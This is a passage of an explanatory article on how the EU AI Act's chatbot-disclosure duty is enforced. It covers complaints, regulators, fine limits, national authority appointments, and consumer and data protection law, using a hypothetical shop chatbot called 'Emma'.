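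National authorities nearly always supervise the use of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the provider's group, so it would not supervise a bank that analyses callers' voices with software from Google. In Hungary, the minister for enterprise development is the market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the Act. The data protection authority that fined Budapest Bank is a separate body, so callers in a similar case today could complain to both.

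### A complaint about "Emma"

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act. Suppose Lena asks a shoe shop's "Emma from support" about a missing parcel, and a friend who works at the shop later tells her that Emma is an AI. Lena can complain without showing that she lost money. A rival shop or a consumer group could complain too.

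She sends her screenshots to Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It became the country's central complaints point for the AI Act on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), and it forwards complaints that fall to other authorities, such as BaFin, which supervises AI in the financial sector. A shoe shop has no specialist regulator, so the Bundesnetzagentur keeps the case.

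The authority must establish that Emma is an AI and who her provider is. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and even its source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, but they usually won't need either to check for a missing label. EU market surveillance law allows officials to obtain product samples under a cover identity, so an official could open the chat as an ordinary customer and record what appears.

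The shop built Emma itself, so it is the provider and the authority can act against it. The authority would hear the shop's side and then order it to add a proper notice. If the shop refused, the authority could take the chatbot off the market. It could also fine the shop. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains that administrative courts review orders, while the criminal divisions of the ordinary courts hear challenges to fines.

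German law does not allow fines against public bodies, so a city that fails to disclose that its chatbot is AI risks only an order. Simmons & Simmons question whether this is compatible with the Act, under which member states decide "to what extent" they fine public authorities. That wording arguably does not let them rule out fines altogether.

Lena has few rights in the procedure. The authority has to take her complaint into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle her to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, she could go to court if a data protection authority told her nothing about her complaint for three months.

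Someone who wants to complain about ChatGPT can use the AI Office's online Complaint Tool, which the European Commission announced on 3 August in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can request information and inspect premises even before it opens a formal investigation. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules. The company can offer commitments, such as adding a spoken notice to every voice conversation, and the AI Office can make these binding and close the case. Otherwise it can order changes and impose a fine. It must publish such decisions and name the company, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

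Lena might get further by taking a complaint about ChatGPT to the Bundesnetzagentur than to the AI Office. A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess the case, and the AI Office must then say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. It has no such deadline if Lena complains to it herself. However, the Bundesnetzagentur can decide not to make the request.

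Complaints are a weak way to find the most convincing chatbots, because the people they fool don't know there is anything to report. Employees do know, and the AI Office has a separate Whistleblower Tool for people who work with AI providers. Germany has also extended its whistleblower protection to reports about breaches of the Act. Lena's friend at the shoe shop could therefore have reported Emma.

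### How large a fine can be

Large companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The AI Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but are not yet large. They have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than 150 million euros in turnover or no more than 129 million euros in total assets.

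| Company | 3% of turnover | Limit that applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | Higher figure | €60 million |
| Large company, turnover of €100 million | €3 million | Higher figure | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover of €100 million | €3 million | Lower figure | €3 million |
| Small company, turnover of €4 million | €120,000 | Lower figure | €120,000 |

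Two companies with turnovers of 100 million euros can therefore face maximum fines that differ by a factor of five, depending mainly on how many people they employ. A company that reads only the European Commission's Guidelines could miss this, because they mention the lower limit only for SMEs. The Commission published them a week before the Omnibus entered into force. A small subsidiary of a large group does not normally qualify for the lower limit, because the EU's size definitions also count the staff and turnover of linked companies.

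For a large company, the fixed amount of 15 million euros is the higher figure until turnover reaches 500 million euros, when 3% of turnover is the same amount. A 15 million euro fine would be 15% of a year's turnover for the large company in the second row, while the first company could be fined at most 3%.

Fines should usually be well below these limits. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how much the company cooperated. A label that disappears for a weekend after a faulty update is much less serious than a chatbot instructed to deny being an AI. The maximum fine for EU institutions is 750,000 euros.

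The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions. For the company with 2 billion euros in annual turnover, the maximum would be about 274,000 euros a day. After eight months at that rate, the total would exceed the maximum fine.

### Which countries have an authority

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the notice duties began, but many missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 member states. A copy of the list from April marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as still awaiting a final national decision.

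The list was also out of date. It had no entry for Finland, Hungary or Denmark, where a law appointing the authorities had been in force since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute checked national laws and draft laws instead. On 17 June 2026, it counted nine countries that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees testing bodies: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France, Poland and Spain, had draft laws, had made announcements or had appointed only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

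Germany moved from the middle group to the first group when its law entered into force on 29 July, four days before the duties began. At least ten countries therefore had their authorities in place on the first day, and others may have joined them since June. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by 1 September. That total doesn't show how many countries have authorities in place, because a single country can account for many of them, as Ireland does with fifteen.

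An appointed authority may also not yet be able to impose fines. The Act requires each member state to adopt its own rules on penalties, and the two surveys list the authorities but do not show whether those rules are in force. Germany is a clear case because its law also sets out the procedure for fines. For the other nine countries, the date of appointment alone does not show whether the authority can impose them.

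The duty to disclose applies even in a country without an authority, but a person there who finds a local shop using an undisclosed chatbot has nobody to enforce the duty under the AI Act. In mid-June, Austria had still not given any body the power to act on a complaint. Its broadcasting and telecoms regulator did have an AI Service Desk, and Treitl and Schreiber (2026) presented the Article 50 duties in the desk's July webinar. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but this often takes years. When the rules began to be enforced, the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on countries giving their authorities enough resources.

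### The first four months

Regulators have so far mainly published guidance. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur runs a service desk for companies, which includes an online tool for estimating a system's level of risk. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has explained both notice duties in detail.

Slovenia's AKOS already departs from the Commission's advice by recommending that providers repeat the chatbot notice several times during use, especially for vulnerable people. The Commission reserves reminders for riskier situations. AKOS could therefore tell a shop that sells in both Slovenia and Germany that its notice appears too rarely, while the German authority has no objection. Data protection authorities can settle such disagreements through a common board whose decisions bind them. Simmons & Simmons point out that the German law contains no comparable procedure even for authorities within Germany.

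A short web and news search on 6 December 2026 found no fine, investigation or court case over the chatbot notice. The search did not cover the notices for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and it could easily have missed a local case. An investigation could also be under way without the public knowing. The AI Office has to tell the company when it opens one, but it has to publish only its final decisions, and it treats complaints as confidential.

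Even if there have been no cases, four months is too short a time to conclude that authorities are ignoring the duty. The Hungarian authority took about five months to fine Budapest Bank, even though it was an established regulator applying a law more than three years old. Several AI Act authorities were still hiring staff or waiting for their legal powers when the duties began.

The same search did not cover audits of how many chatbots comply, and such a count would be difficult to do well. Reading companies' documentation, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* did, is not enough, because the documentation may not match what users see. An auditor would have to open each chat as a new customer, from a device in the EU, and record what appears before typing anything. The auditor would then have to ask the chat whether it is human, and repeat the test on WhatsApp, by email and by phone, where suppliers'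 default notices often do not appear.

The hardest part of measuring compliance would be deciding which chats to count. A chat with no AI label may have an employee answering, in which case no notice is required. But an audit that included only chats labelled as AI would miss the worst offenders. Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's records to find out which chats use AI, so they are better placed than researchers to produce a reliable figure. They must also report to the Commission every year, although they don't have to count missing chatbot notices separately.

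### Consumer law reaches the shop

Other laws apply to chatbots that don't disclose they are AI, and some cover companies that Article 50(1) does not. The most useful is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading commercial practices. Reed Smith says a missing AI disclosure could be a misleading omission, particularly in advertising and influencer marketing.

An omission is misleading if it hides information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A court would therefore ask whether Lena would have acted differently had she known about the AI. She almost certainly would not have if she was asking about opening hours. For a sales call, a consumer group could cite the experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which disclosure sharply reduced purchases. The greeting "Hi, I'm Emma from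 support" next to a woman's photograph is easier to challenge because it creates a false impression instead of only omitting information.

The ban applies to traders, so it covers a shop that rents a chatbot and switches off the label, even though only the supplier has a duty under Article 50(1). Consumers harmed by a misleading practice can also claim compensation and, depending on national law, a lower price or the end of the contract, none of which Article 85 provides. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations can take the shop to court without waiting for a regulator.

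Approved consumer organisations can also sue under the AI Act on behalf of many consumers. The Act was added to the list of laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which allows such suits, and the Omnibus brought that change into effect when it entered into force in July. An organisation could ask a court to stop a provider from running a chatbot without a notice, and would not have to prove that any particular customer lost money.

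Rules on information before a contract are less help. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to describe the main characteristics of what they sell. If someone subscribes to weekly coaching with "Daniel", the fact that Daniel is an AI is surely a main characteristic, so the seller must disclose it before the customer pays. But a chatbot that answers a question about shoe sizes is not a characteristic of the shoes, so this rule doesn't require the seller to disclose that the chatbot is an AI.

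The GDPR does not require chatbots to identify themselves, but it does require companies to process personal data fairly and transparently, and to tell people who receives what they write. A customer who tells a chatbot called "Emma" about an illness may not expect her words to reach a chatbot supplier and a model company. A data protection authority could object to that even if the chat clearly disclosed that "Emma" was an AI. It can fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, more than the limit for Article 50.

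### A right to ask for a human

In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson (2026) reported on the website of the Irish radio station Newstalk that shoppers would soon be able to insist on human help. Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing the new EU rules.

The finance ministry's role suggests that the right is much narrower than the headline. The right fits Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as insurance or a bank account opened online. If a company uses online tools such as a chatbot to explain the product, the customer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The company must provide this help in the language of its pre-contract information. It could offer a phone call, as Wilson describes, or let an employee take over the chat.

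Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. Two weeks later, Wilson wrote that the right was coming "soon", so Ireland appears to have missed the deadline. The delay matters to customers because they normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

The directive does not cover online shoe shops. Lena can ask "Emma" for an employee, but EU law does not oblige the shop to provide one. The GDPR gives her a separate right to human intervention when a company's fully automated decision seriously affects her. That right applies if a chatbot alone rejects her credit application, for example, but is unlikely to cover a missing parcel.
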